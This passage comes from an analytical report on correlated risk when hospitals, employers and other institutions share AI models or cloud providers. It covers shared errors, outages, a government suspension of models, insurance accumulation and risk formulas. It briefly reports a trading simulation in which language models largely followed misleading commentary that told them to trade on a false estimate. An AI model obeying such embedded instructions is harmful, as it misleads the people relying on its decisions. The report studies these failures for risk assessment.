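Part of that gap may be justified, since all the firms in a market were filling the same job. The simulation also makes rejection common by design. Gorecki and Hardt found that, in other prediction tasks, people were rarely excluded everywhere with no recourse, although they agree that the models are similar. The two results are compatible because similar models can exclude many people when each model rejects most applicants, but very few when each is only occasionally wrong.

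### Hard cases and shared faults

All of these comparisons are weakened by the fact that some cases are harder than others. If half the patients in the three-hospital example are easy, with a 2% error rate, and half are hard, with an 18% error rate, each hospital still errs on 10% overall. Even if the tools are independent within each half, the expected share of triple failures is the average of 0.02³ and 0.18³, or 0.29%. The ratio is therefore 2.9, even though the hospitals have only difficult patients in common.

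In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested how much this matters on data from the same two leaderboards. They estimated each question's difficulty from the models' answers, then measured how much the models agreed beyond what question difficulty and model ability would explain. The excess agreement mostly shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. Taken alone, this result would undo much of the case that models share errors.

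But when they repeated the analysis with only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, the correlation seemed to disappear. When every model in the sample fails on the same question, the method treats the question as hard. The researchers could tell that some questions were hard mainly for OpenAI's models only after they added more varied models. Shared error is therefore most difficult to measure when nearly all the models share it.

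Jo and colleagues conclude that there is some real monoculture in the Hugging Face data, where models cluster by who made them and how. They can't tell whether the same is true of the Helm data. They recommend that evaluators choose a varied set of models, justify their definition of independence in advance, and check whether the result holds under several reasonable definitions.

The explanation for a joint failure matters little to the patient because, as Toups and colleagues point out, the harm is the same whether the case was hard or the systems had a common flaw. The plain count of joint failures is therefore the right figure for estimating the size of the risk. The explanation does matter for deciding what to do. If the letters go wrong because the patients' records are incomplete, a second model will be wrong too, and the money is better spent on the records.

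### When models share information

Models can also fail together because they receive the same information. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied this with simulated financial traders. They gave seven language models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price movements, and analysts' views. They worked out how strongly each model traded on the gap, subtracted that part, and checked whether the remainders moved together across models.

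The two models' remainders tended to match, and they matched more closely when the models were more capable. A pair's average capability, measured on general tests unrelated to finance, explained about half of the variation in how closely the remainders matched. Whether the two models came from the same provider made no statistically significant difference. Ross and colleagues also estimate the risk floor, and find that about half of a single model's remaining variance would persist however many models traded.

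The result on capability fits what *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found for accuracy, but the result on providers is weak evidence. Seven models make only 21 pairs. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so with one left out, only three pairs could have shared a provider. Three is far too few to rule out an effect, and the study with 349 models did find one. The pairs also overlap, with each model appearing in six, so the statistics look more certain than they are.

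The researchers then let the models trade in a simulated market for one asset. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. The other participants were *noise traders*, who bought and sold at random. When the models had an accurate signal of the true value, the market price tracked that value more closely as the share of models among the traders rose. The models' similar behavior was useful in this case because they were right.

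Next, every model received eight pieces of commentary in every round, all claiming that the signal was 25 to 30% too high. This time, prices became less accurate as the share of models rose. With only models trading, prices were five to seven times further from the true value than with only noise traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in the trial, moved the price in the right direction only 42% of the time, whereas it had always done so with neutral commentary.

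This was a harsh test because the misleading commentary also instructed the models to trade on the lower estimate. The test therefore partly measured how obedient they were. Each simulated market contained only one family of model, so the experiment did not show whether a mixture would have done better. The paper's mathematics suggests that a mixture would not fix errors caused by the common information, since every family reads it.

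That part of the argument applies to hospitals more easily than the trading does. If three hospitals use different models that all look up doses in the same national guideline, a misprint in the guideline will lead all three to get the dose wrong. An inventory of shared components that lists only models and cloud providers would miss the shared guideline. Ross and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether the same patterns appear outside their simulated markets.

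### One vendor and 156 employers

Field evidence is rare because it requires records from many institutions. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, got them from a single vendor, pymetrics, which screened job applicants for 156 employers. The data cover about 3.4 million applicants and 4.2 million applications between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants play short online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each position, a model compares their play with that of the employer's existing staff and either recommends them or doesn't. The study follows real people across institutions, which the leaderboard studies can't do, although the models it covers are not language models.

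Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if their decisions were independent, roughly 3% (0.418⁴) of people applying to four positions would be rejected from all of them, and about 0.02% of those applying to ten. The paper's own comparison, which accounts for each position's rejection rate, also shows significantly more people rejected everywhere than chance would produce.

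Some repeated rejections occurred because different employers shared 42 of the models, so anyone who applied to two employers with the same model got exactly the same score from both. But few people applied to two such employers. Most of the repeated rejections came from different models scoring the same game results. Pymetrics stored and reused these results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against an applicant throughout that time.

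The researchers also asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. Each of the 939 people with usable results got a recommendation from at least 52 of them, but nobody applies for 495 kinds of job. When the simulation limited people to positions related to those they had actually applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%. If the rejections had been independent, 10 applications would have been enough.

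To show that the pattern comes from having one vendor, Bommasani and colleagues compared it with an earlier experiment, in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Total rejection in that experiment was about as common as it would be if employers decided independently. The comparison is less convincing than it looks, because the economists had designed the applications to be equally appealing apart from the traits they were studying, which removed most of the ordinary reasons for employers to agree. Pymetrics' applicants were real people who differed in ability, and the data don't include how well rejected applicants would have done the job. Some of the excess in total rejections may therefore come from good judgement that many employers would share.

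The same data show that replacing local assessments with an aggregate one can hide problems. US regulators compare how often a selection process picks people from different racial groups. Under the *four-fifths rule*, they may investigate if one group's rate is less than 80% of the highest group's and the difference is statistically significant. When all positions were pooled, pymetrics passed for every group. When positions were tested separately, 10.6% of those with enough data failed for Black applicants, and about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to the positions that failed. Pooling hid these failures because positions with large gaps averaged out with positions that had none.

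### When people compete for the same places

Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg argued in 2024 that applicants can gain on average when all firms use one model, because the same number of people get jobs but more of them may get the one they prefer. Suppose two firms have one vacancy each. If they rank applicants identically, the top candidate gets both offers, takes the job she prefers and leaves the other for the runner-up. If they rank applicants independently, two applicants may get one offer each and have to take it, even if they would rather swap.

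*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* tests this in a simulated market of 60 applicants and 30 firms with one vacancy each. Peng and Garg, whose theory it tests, are among its authors. The people who found jobs got closest to their first choice when every firm used the same model. People who could send only a few applications were also at less of a disadvantage in that case. When the firms ranked applicants at random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, but only about twice as likely when the firms shared a model.

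The firms did less well. Among the markets that used language models, the applicants whom human raters scored highest were least likely to be hired when every firm used the same randomly chosen model. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) had predicted this loss in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. These applicants were most likely to be hired when each firm used a recent model from one of several companies, even though those models were more alike than randomly chosen ones. In this case, the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

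Monoculture also has disadvantages for some applicants. *Monoculture Robust Learning* summarises Peng and Garg's work as showing that monoculture makes outcomes much more variable for high-risk individuals. Hedden and Raghavan are generally sceptical of the objection that monoculture excludes people, but they suggest that it might hold if it is about people's chances, because even if the same number of people end up jobless under monoculture, fewer of them had any chance of a job.

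How far this argument applies depends on whether the institutions are allocating something scarce. The referral office has a fixed number of urgent appointments, so when it wrongly ranks a patient as routine, somebody else gets the place. But omitting a test result from one patient's discharge letter does not give another patient a correct one, so if three institutions fail the same patient this way, nobody else gains.

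### Whether people make different mistakes

Human review is supposed to keep different deployments from making the same errors. It can do that only if reviewers' mistakes differ from the model's and from each other's, and there are reasons to doubt both.

Toups and colleagues compared two AI models and two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions, each with a biopsy result. Relative to what independence predicts, the dermatologists failed on the same pictures even more often than the models did. The models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than expected on the darkest skin and slightly less often on the lightest, while the dermatologists' joint failures showed no significant difference by skin tone. Two dermatologists are a very small sample, but the comparison suggests that decisions made by different people are not necessarily independent.

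People might also absorb a model's errors by consulting it. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for this on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. Three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 questions whose outcomes were already known, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the figure.

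The correlation between the three models' errors can't support Spiro's conclusion that they are practically one oracle. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. If two people wrote down random numbers close to 50% for every question, their errors would correlate at more than 0.9, because both forecasts would be too low whenever the event happened and too high whenever it didn't. Spiro compares the models with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, not from these questions.

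The evidence on whether people copied the models is more useful. Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and checked whether the crowd's forecast had moved towards the models' answers. It had moved slightly, but the crowd was also moving towards the truth as news came in. Once Spiro allowed for that, the remaining movement towards the models was too small to distinguish from zero.

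This is weak evidence that people resist AI errors. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured. It compared the last forecast before November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT had been out for two months. Metaculus users are also practised forecasters who were far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them, unlike a junior doctor with forty letters to approve.

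Before ChatGPT existed, the crowd was already overoptimistic on roughly the same topics as the models, which suggests that the models learned some human errors from human writing. The comparison covers only five topics, so the overlap may be a coincidence. But if the pattern is real, a reviewer who has never used the model could still miss its mistake by making the same one.

### Testing one model with several uses

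Most of these studies compare different models on the same task. Assessing a hospital, a referral office and a benefits agency that share a language model requires studies of one model on different tasks, and there are hardly any. The text experiments in *Picking on the Same Person* came close, but no person appeared in more than one task. The pymetrics data follow real people, but all the employers were doing the same task, screening job applicants. Nobody has published a test that follows the same people through all three institutions.

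Researchers could test this by inventing a set of patients, writing full records for them and submitting each patient to all three institutions. Using invented patients avoids having to link private records, although the invented records will be tidier than real ones. Each institution would run its own deployment as it normally does, with its own instructions, reference documents and staff review, and would define in advance what counts as a failure. Each case needs several runs because language models can answer the same question differently each time. Clinicians who haven't seen the output would rate how difficult each case is, so that the ratings don't depend on the models.

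The most informative step would be for one institution to replace the shared model after the first round with another of similar accuracy and run the same patients again. If the joint failures drop, the shared model caused the difference. If they don't, the more likely causes are hard cases, common reference documents or faults that both models have.

The number of patients needed depends on the error rates. If each institution fails 10% of patients and the failures are independent, all three institutions should fail the same patient about once in 1,000 patients, so 20 such cases in 1,000 would stand out clearly. If each makes a serious error on only 1%, the expected rate of triple failures falls to one in a million, and the researchers would do better to look at pairs. Among 5,000 patients, independent errors would produce about 0.5 joint failures for each pair of institutions, so even five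 would need explaining.

Clinicians and caseworkers would need 1,250 hours to check one run of 5,000 patients through three institutions, at five minutes per output. A single hospital would not commit that much staff time, but divided among the 139 trusts that use the Federated Data Platform, it comes to about nine hours each.

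## Assessing the loss of a shared model or cloud service

All of these tests assume that the model is running. If it stops, everyone who uses it loses it at the same time. Institutions prepare for this with *continuity plans*, which set out how staff will work while a system is down. A hospital's plan may be adequate for losing the model, since doctors wrote discharge letters without AI until very recently. But it probably assumes that the backup supplier and the agency for temporary doctors will be working normally during the outage.

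A shared service can fail because of a bad update, a cloud fault or a mistake by the provider. A government can also order it switched off, or a supplier can withdraw. These losses differ a lot in how long they last and in how much a careful deployer could learn about them beforehand.

### A faulty update

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024 it sent its customers a routine file of instructions for detecting attacks. The file required 21 inputs but the software supplied only 20, so the software read past the end of the list and crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. About 8.5 million machines had crashed by then, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

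In a 2025 paper in *JAMA Network Open*, researchers at the University of California San Diego measured the crash's effect on American hospitals by comparing scans of the hospitals' internet-facing systems from before, during and after it. Healthcare Brew reports that 759 of the 2,232 hospitals the researchers could scan (34%) had network disruptions. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 dealt directly with patient care.

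The scans covered only systems visible from the internet, so the true number may be higher. But some of the disruptions counted may have had another cause, because part of Microsoft's cloud failed at about the same time for a different reason, and CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not confirmed their findings with the hospitals. The study also didn't measure harm to patients. Still, it is a rare count of a shared failure in health care, made by outside researchers who could look at all the hospitals at once.

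A hospital's own plan could have covered the loss of its computers. Mass General Brigham, whose hospitals tested the revised sepsis model, uses planned downtime as drills in which clinicians write on paper. After the real outage, it still had to rush to update its electronic records, according to Healthcare Brew.

But no hospital could have caught the fault by being careful with updates. Many customers had set CrowdStrike's program to hold back new versions until others had tried them, but that setting did not apply to the detection files, which went to everyone at once. A hospital that had never bought CrowdStrike could be affected too. In England the crash disrupted EMIS, a record system used by more than half of family doctors' practices. A hospital's plan would not normally list the security software of its local practices.

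### A cloud fault

Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a major outage in October 2025 in its Northern Virginia region, which many companies depend on. The outage began with DynamoDB, a database service. InfoQ (2025) traces the failure to a hidden defect in the automated system that manages DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the internet's address book. Two copies of a program were updating the same entry. One was running late and overwrote the new list of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old list as out of date, which left no addresses, so software could not find the database.

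According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region*, the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours, from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October to 2:20 p.m. the next day. The database errors ended in less than three hours. Knock-on problems, such as those with the equipment that spreads traffic across servers, accounted for most of the remaining time. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) puts the total at over 15 hours and lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the services affected.

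The usual precaution is to run a system in several *availability zones*, which are separate groups of data centres within one region. This didn't help, because the fault affected the database service for the whole region. Akamai adds that some customers' written instructions for switching over relied on AWS controls that were themselves unavailable. Akamai competes with AWS and so has a reason to stress this, but the problem is real, and it is easy to miss because the instructions would have worked in any drill held while AWS was working normally.

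Location was also a poor guide to who would be affected. Lloyds Bank customers and users of the British tax authority's website had trouble that day, although the fault was in Virginia. A plan that records only where an institution keeps its own data would not have shown this risk.

Assessors can get a history of such failures from the supplier. AWS, for example, promises to publish a summary after any outage with broad and significant customer impact, and to keep it available for at least five years. If several deployers' logs show a failure on the same date, an assessor can use these summaries to help determine whether the failures had the same cause.

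### The provider's own outages

AI providers have outages much more often than that. The Next Web (2026) counted roughly 166 incidents on OpenAI's status page over about nine months, or 18 a month, although many were probably minor.

Providers cause some outages themselves. According to OpenAI, a change to its traffic routing on 14 July 2026 accidentally sent too many ChatGPT users to too few servers, and some of them could not load the site or sign in for about 40 minutes. In another incident, an OpenAI update was incompatible with an internal login service, causing errors across ChatGPT, Codex (its coding tool) and the API, through which other companies' software uses its models.

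Deployers can learn about the loss of a shared model or cloud service from their own records. Short outages happen often enough for a hospital to know how many to expect, and its staff get some practice at working around them.

Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that the network-testing company Ookla compared several services using 3.72 million problem reports submitted by US users between 1 January 2025 and 16 April 2026. Ookla counted a "high-signal disruption day" whenever a service received more than ten times its own median number of daily reports.

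| Period | Disruption days across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot |
|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | 6 |
| October to December 2025 | 16 |
| January to March 2026 | 51 |

Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. These figures come from user reports, so they depend on how many users each service has and how annoyed they get, and they don't show that Claude was twenty times less reliable than ChatGPT. Ookla also calculated each service's median over the whole period. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025 and many more users later, so growth alone would push some of its later days over the threshold. ChatGPT had a high median, so a day needed a very large number of reports to qualify. It had four of the five days with the most reports for any AI service, including about 68,000 on 2 December 2025.

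The count adds up each service's days with problems separately, so it does not measure how often two services fail together, which is more important than the ranking for a hospital choosing a backup.

### The morning of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the same Thursday morning. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but that all three rarely go down at once. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* points out that Google's own service history shows no matching incident for Gemini, and that some early reports had included Gemini based on user complaints.

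The companies' incident records give the following times, in UTC:

| Service | Errors began | Service recovered | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 16:55 | A "routing error" for the first 34 minutes; no cause given for a second period of errors |

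Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the records and found that all three services were affected together for 93 minutes. This figure runs from ChatGPT's first errors to Claude's full recovery, so it somewhat overstates the severity of the disruption. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's incident log, classes the incident as minor. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's log, shows that all but two Claude models had recovered by 15:25. Many users could therefore have got an answer from at least one of the three services during part of the overlap.

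The Claude and Grok outages, at least, seem likely to have had the same cause. The two services failed seven minutes apart. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apologised for the Memphis outage to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic is one of those partners, and had announced earlier in the year an agreement to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 processors. But neither company has confirmed the link, and Claude recovered 51 minutes before Grok.

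ChatGPT's failure looks separate because it began more than an hour later and OpenAI gave a different cause. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) concludes that no public information confirms a common cause for all three. CircleID reports that AWS, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare had reported no major incidents at the time, which makes a shared cloud fault less likely but doesn't rule one out.

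A rough calculation gives an idea of how surprising the overlap was. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* lists the companies' own figures for 90 days: 99.64% uptime for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website. If their outages were independent, the two would be down together for

*0.0036 × 0.006 × 2,160 hours ≈ 0.047 hours*

or just under three minutes in 90 days. The 93 minutes on 3 September equal about eight years of that. This isn't proof of a connection, because unrelated outages do occasionally coincide and people only do the sum after they have. The uptime figures also may not treat partial outages in the same way. And outages can cluster without any shared fault, for example because engineers at all the companies change their systems during American working hours, when demand is also high.

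A hospital that used Claude and kept ChatGPT in reserve would have had a plan that looked sound, because it listed two suppliers. The hospital would have switched to ChatGPT successfully at about half past one, but lost it 80 minutes later.

Deployers' own logs are also an imprecise record of such a day. Duke IT's *AI* (2026), a notice to users at Duke University, declared the OpenAI problem resolved at 18:33 UTC, more than an hour and a half after OpenAI did. Anyone comparing logs from many institutions would have to allow for such delays, because they could make one outage look like several.

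### A legal order

The longest of these losses resulted from a government order rather than a technical fault. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, over national security concerns. Dunham (2026), in *The case for keeping your AI options open*, reports that the suspension applied to every customer in the world. Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days, more than thirty times as long as the AWS outage.

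How much work this stopped is unknown. Dunham describes what could happen to a company in that position, such as a stalled hiring process or a tool for coaching managers that disappears halfway through annual reviews, but gives no cases where this did happen. The order named two models, so customers could presumably switch to Anthropic's older ones. That would keep a tool running, but the hospital might never have tested the older model on its own patients. It would have to repeat at least part of its local assessment during the disruption, or go without.

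Almost no continuity plan would have revealed this risk. Plans generally cover outages that last hours or perhaps a couple of days, and a provider's past outages don't help predict what a government will do. Dunham cites a policy analysis that called the episode unprecedented for the AI industry. A hospital in Leeds or Lyon also had no contract with the body that made the decision, no vote in it and no right to appeal.

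A second supplier may offer less protection against a government restriction than against a technical fault. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon are all American, so one government could in principle restrict several of them together. Michael Pelosi of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, used the suspension to argue that organisations should control their own "off switch". He has an interest in the argument because Cohere sells alternatives to the American models, but he is right that customers depended on a decision they could not influence.

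### A supplier's exit

Suppliers sometimes shut down permanently. When the British IT company 2e2 collapsed in 2013, its administrators asked customers for a total of nearly £1 million to keep its data centre running while they moved their data out. A customer might have planned for a failed server, but these customers had to agree with one another, within days, to fund the whole data centre.

AI providers also routinely retire old models. They usually give notice, so a deployer can plan for it, but every institution using the model has to test a replacement in the same few months. When institutions share a platform, a contract can set the deadline, as with the NHS's agreement with Palantir, which ends in 2029.

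A deployer may lose a service because of a supplier it has never dealt with. Particle.news' *Anthropic Secures All of SpaceX's Colossus 1 to Lift Claude Capacity* reports that Elon Musk said SpaceX could take back the computing power it leases to Anthropic if it judged that Claude was harming humanity. Particle.news is an aggregator, and the contract's terms could be narrower than Musk's remark. If Musk described the terms correctly, a dispute between SpaceX and Anthropic could slow or interrupt a service that a hospital buys only from Anthropic.

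A hospital can assess part of this risk in its local plan by reading its contract, finding out how much notice it would get and checking whether it can export its data. But it can't find out whether other suppliers could take on all the customers who would be looking to switch at the same time.

### Two suppliers on one foundation

A deployer that has contracts with separate AI suppliers can still depend on a service they share. If a bank's main AI supplier and its backup rent servers in the same cloud region, a fault there stops both.

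A failure in such a layer affected OpenAI's customers on 23 July 2026, when ChatGPT, Codex and the API had errors for up to six hours and 42 minutes. OpenAI attributed the problem to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider. Service partly recovered after three and a half hours, but then the same provider's automatic defences against attack caused more disruption. BTW Media counts 18 affected components on OpenAI's status page and notes that OpenAI did not name the provider. Customers therefore could not tell from the published account whether their backups relied on the same company. BTW Media also notes that the company that signs the contract doesn't always control the equipment.

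Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a report on this kind of dependence in November 2026. According to the university's summary, *AI Resilience* (2026), AI systems that seem independent can share underlying weaknesses, so failures could spread across businesses and whole industries. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) reports that the systems often share infrastructure, data and ways of making decisions. Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) stresses data and decision-making, since systems from different providers can fail in similar ways if they use similar data and decision rules.

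The warning about data and decisions is consistent with the studies of correlated errors, and the warning about infrastructure is consistent with the July outage and probably with the Memphis one. Testing the models' answers would not reveal that the models run in the same building, so a deployer also needs an inventory of servers and networks.

Market shares give a first idea of how likely two suppliers are to overlap. Synergy Research Group estimated that in the third quarter of 2025 Amazon had 29% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. For language models, Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that in 2025 Anthropic took 40% of what businesses spent on API access, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo had put OpenAI's share at 50% in 2023, so the shares at the end of 2026 may be quite different.

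If two AI suppliers each picked a cloud at random in proportion to Synergy's shares, the chance that both picked the same one of the big three would be

*0.29² + 0.20² + 0.13² ≈ 0.14*

or about one in seven. The real chance could be a good deal higher, because suppliers in one field tend to want the same features and the same locations. Shares by brand can also hide a connection completely. Claude and Grok compete for customers and would appear as separate lines in any table of model providers, yet one of them rents computers from the other's owner.

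Institutions that share a model don't always lose it at the same time. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own cloud, so software that uses them there can keep working when ChatGPT is down, though it would still repeat the models' mistakes.

To find these dependencies, a deployer has to ask each supplier where its model runs, who provides the network and the login system, and which companies these services depend on. EU rules already require banks to record important subcontractors, and a large bank may get answers, but a small hospital probably won't. The supplier itself may not know which companies its providers depend on.

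### When everyone moves at once

Even a backup that shares nothing with the main supplier can fail if too many customers switch to it at the same time. On 4 June 2024, when ChatGPT was down for several hours, Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity also had outages. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reports that Perplexity was over capacity because of a surge in requests. Claude's website showed a different error, so the surge explains at most some of that day's outages.

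The size of a surge is easy to estimate. If a provider with a share *s* of all traffic fails, and its customers spread themselves over the others in proportion to size, the load on each of the others rises by

*s / (1 − s)*

If a provider with a 40% share failed, the others would have to carry 67% more traffic than usual. If one with a 27% share failed, they would have to carry 37% more. If everyone leaving the 40% provider chose the one with 27%, its load would rise by 148%. Menlo's percentages measure spending, which is only a rough stand-in for traffic, but the loss of any large provider would still leave the others with much more to carry.

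Providers don't seem to have much spare capacity. Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* describes the company adding capacity after a surge in adoption. Until the deal, Anthropic had cut some paying users' limits at peak hours, even when nothing was wrong. OpenAI's routing mistake of 14 July is a small example of overload. ChatGPT had enough servers in total, but requests failed when too much traffic reached too few of them.

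However, most customers would not move within minutes. Ticong notes that software tied to one company's API switches automatically only if somebody has set it up to, and that coding tools may stay down until engineers reroute them. Many people would wait. These delays keep the surge small at present, but the danger grows as institutions follow good advice and set up automatic switching. If every hospital switched automatically to the same second model, all their requests would start reaching it in the first minute.

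Ticong suggests testing a backup by temporarily removing the main model and checking that employees can finish the same task without asking for new access or waiting for an engineer. This sensible drill would expose missing passwords, incompatible software and untrained staff. But it would not show whether the backup can handle a surge in demand when many institutions switch at once, because everybody else is still using the main model during the drill. Institutions could learn that only from a joint exercise in which many of them switch together, or from a firm figure from the supplier for the capacity it has reserved.

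People are a limited backup too. Suppose that writing a discharge letter without the tool takes an extra 15 minutes and a trust discharges 20 patients a day. The trust would need five more hours of a doctor's time, and could probably find them by asking someone to stay late or ringing an agency. If all 139 trusts on the Federated Data Platform used the tool and lost it on the same day, they would need 695 hours, or about 87 extra eight-hour shifts. Many would ring the same agencies, so plans that were reasonable for each trust alone would rely on the same spare doctors.

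### What insurers do about simultaneous claims

Insurers have long worried about *accumulation*, meaning many claims from one event. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, and each has a 1% chance a year of making a £1 million claim. On average, the insurer will pay £10 million a year. If the claims are unrelated, it will rarely pay more than £20 million in a year. If they all come from one shared fault, it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £1 billion in the other. The average is still £10 million, but the insurer must have £1 billion available or go bankrupt.

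This explains the alarm in *AI risks could push insurers to their limits* (2026), an account of the Zurich and St. Gallen report, which says such risks are becoming harder to price. An insurer can normally limit its exposure by covering customers of many different providers. But in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*, Rosanes (2026) tells insurance brokers that losses can spread even where the providers differ. The insurer then has the same problem as the bank with two suppliers on one cloud, but across every policy it has sold.

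Insurers already restrict how much they pay for shared technology failures. Policies that cover lost income from a supplier's outage often have a *waiting period* of around 8 to 12 hours before cover begins, and a lower payment limit than for failures of the customer's own systems. The 93-minute outage on 3 September would have ended well within the waiting period. The AWS outage would have outlasted it for some customers, but not for those who were back online early that morning. The 19-day suspension of Anthropic's models was long enough, but many policies exclude losses caused by a government's actions.

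Customers therefore bear much of the loss themselves. For the CrowdStrike crash, DHInsights gives loss estimates of $5 billion to $10 billion for Fortune 500 companies and close to $2 billion for health care. The analytics firm Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20% of the Fortune 500 companies' losses, because policies had low limits and large companies had agreed to high deductibles.

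Exclusions for AI are newer. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader clause that excludes almost any use of AI from several types of professional and management liability policy. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG and Great American had also asked US regulators for permission to offer exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them then. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that caused 10,000 losses at once.

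These clauses mostly concern liability, such as a claim from a patient harmed by a wrong letter, so they matter more for shared errors than for outages. They are also optional, and some insurers offer cover for AI failures instead. Munich Re, for example, has since 2018 sold cover for AI systems that perform worse than promised. A deployer should check what its own policy covers before counting insurance as a safeguard in its risk assessment.

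NHS trusts mostly do not use this insurance market to cover negligence claims. They pay into a common scheme run by NHS Resolution, a public body, which sets each trust's contribution largely from its activity and past claims. A fault in a shared model would lead to claims on the scheme from many trusts at once, a risk that past claims would not have revealed.

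## Calculating the combined risk and assembling the assessment

NHS Resolution, like anyone who assesses many deployments together, needs to estimate both the claims in an average year and how bad a bad year could be. Adding up the local estimates gives the average. The spread around it depends on how closely the deployments' failures are related. Two short formulas, one from statistics and one from nuclear safety, show how much difference this makes.

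### The risk floor

Suppose N deployments are equally risky. The harm each one causes in a year varies around its average with *variance* σ² (the average squared distance from the mean). Any two of them have correlation ρ, which is 0 if their bad years are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The variance of the total is N lots of σ², plus ρσ² for each of the N(N − 1) ways to pair one deployment with another. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

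*[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²*

The first term is the risk specific to each deployment. It shrinks as N grows because good years at some hospitals offset bad years at others. The second term, the risk floor, doesn't depend on N. With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the variance is 0.55 for ten deployments, 0.505 for a hundred and 0.5005 for a thousand, so adding the last 900 hospitals barely reduces it. With ρ = 0, it would fall from 0.1 for ten deployments to 0.001 for a thousand.

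The same formula gives the number of independent deployments that would have the same spread:

*effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)*

With ρ = 0.5, a hundred hospitals are equivalent to about two independent ones. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), which is about AI systems that check other AI systems, cites a measurement in which nine language models from seven families, acting as judges, provided the equivalent of roughly two independent votes. This implies a ρ of about 0.44.

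Ross and colleagues, whose trading study uses the variance formula, point out that a more capable model may lower σ² while raising ρ. Ordinary benchmarks don't measure either quantity. Suppose hospitals replace a model with σ² = 0.020 and ρ = 0.5 with one that has σ² = 0.015 and ρ = 0.8. Each hospital would approve the change because the variance of its own results would fall by a quarter, but the floor, ρσ², would rise from 0.010 to 0.012.

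Variance is still a poor measure of disaster risk. A health ministry planning for an emergency wants to know the chance that many hospitals fail in the same year.

### A hundred hospitals

Engineers have a simple model for this, which they developed for backup equipment. A power station might have two pumps where one would do. If each fails one time in a hundred, both should fail together only one time in 10,000, unless the same crew fitted both with the wrong seal. Fleming's *beta factor* allows for the crew. It splits each unit's failure probability p into two parts:

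*p = (1 − β)p + βp*

The first part comes from causes that affect only that unit. The second comes from shared faults, which stop every unit at once, so β is the share of each unit's risk that is common to all. With β = 0.1, both pumps fail about one time in 1,000. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the beta factor is still the default model of common-cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems.

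Now take 100 hospitals, each with a 1% chance a year that its AI tool fails seriously. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more hospitals fail in the same year is

*Σ C(100, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 10 to 100*

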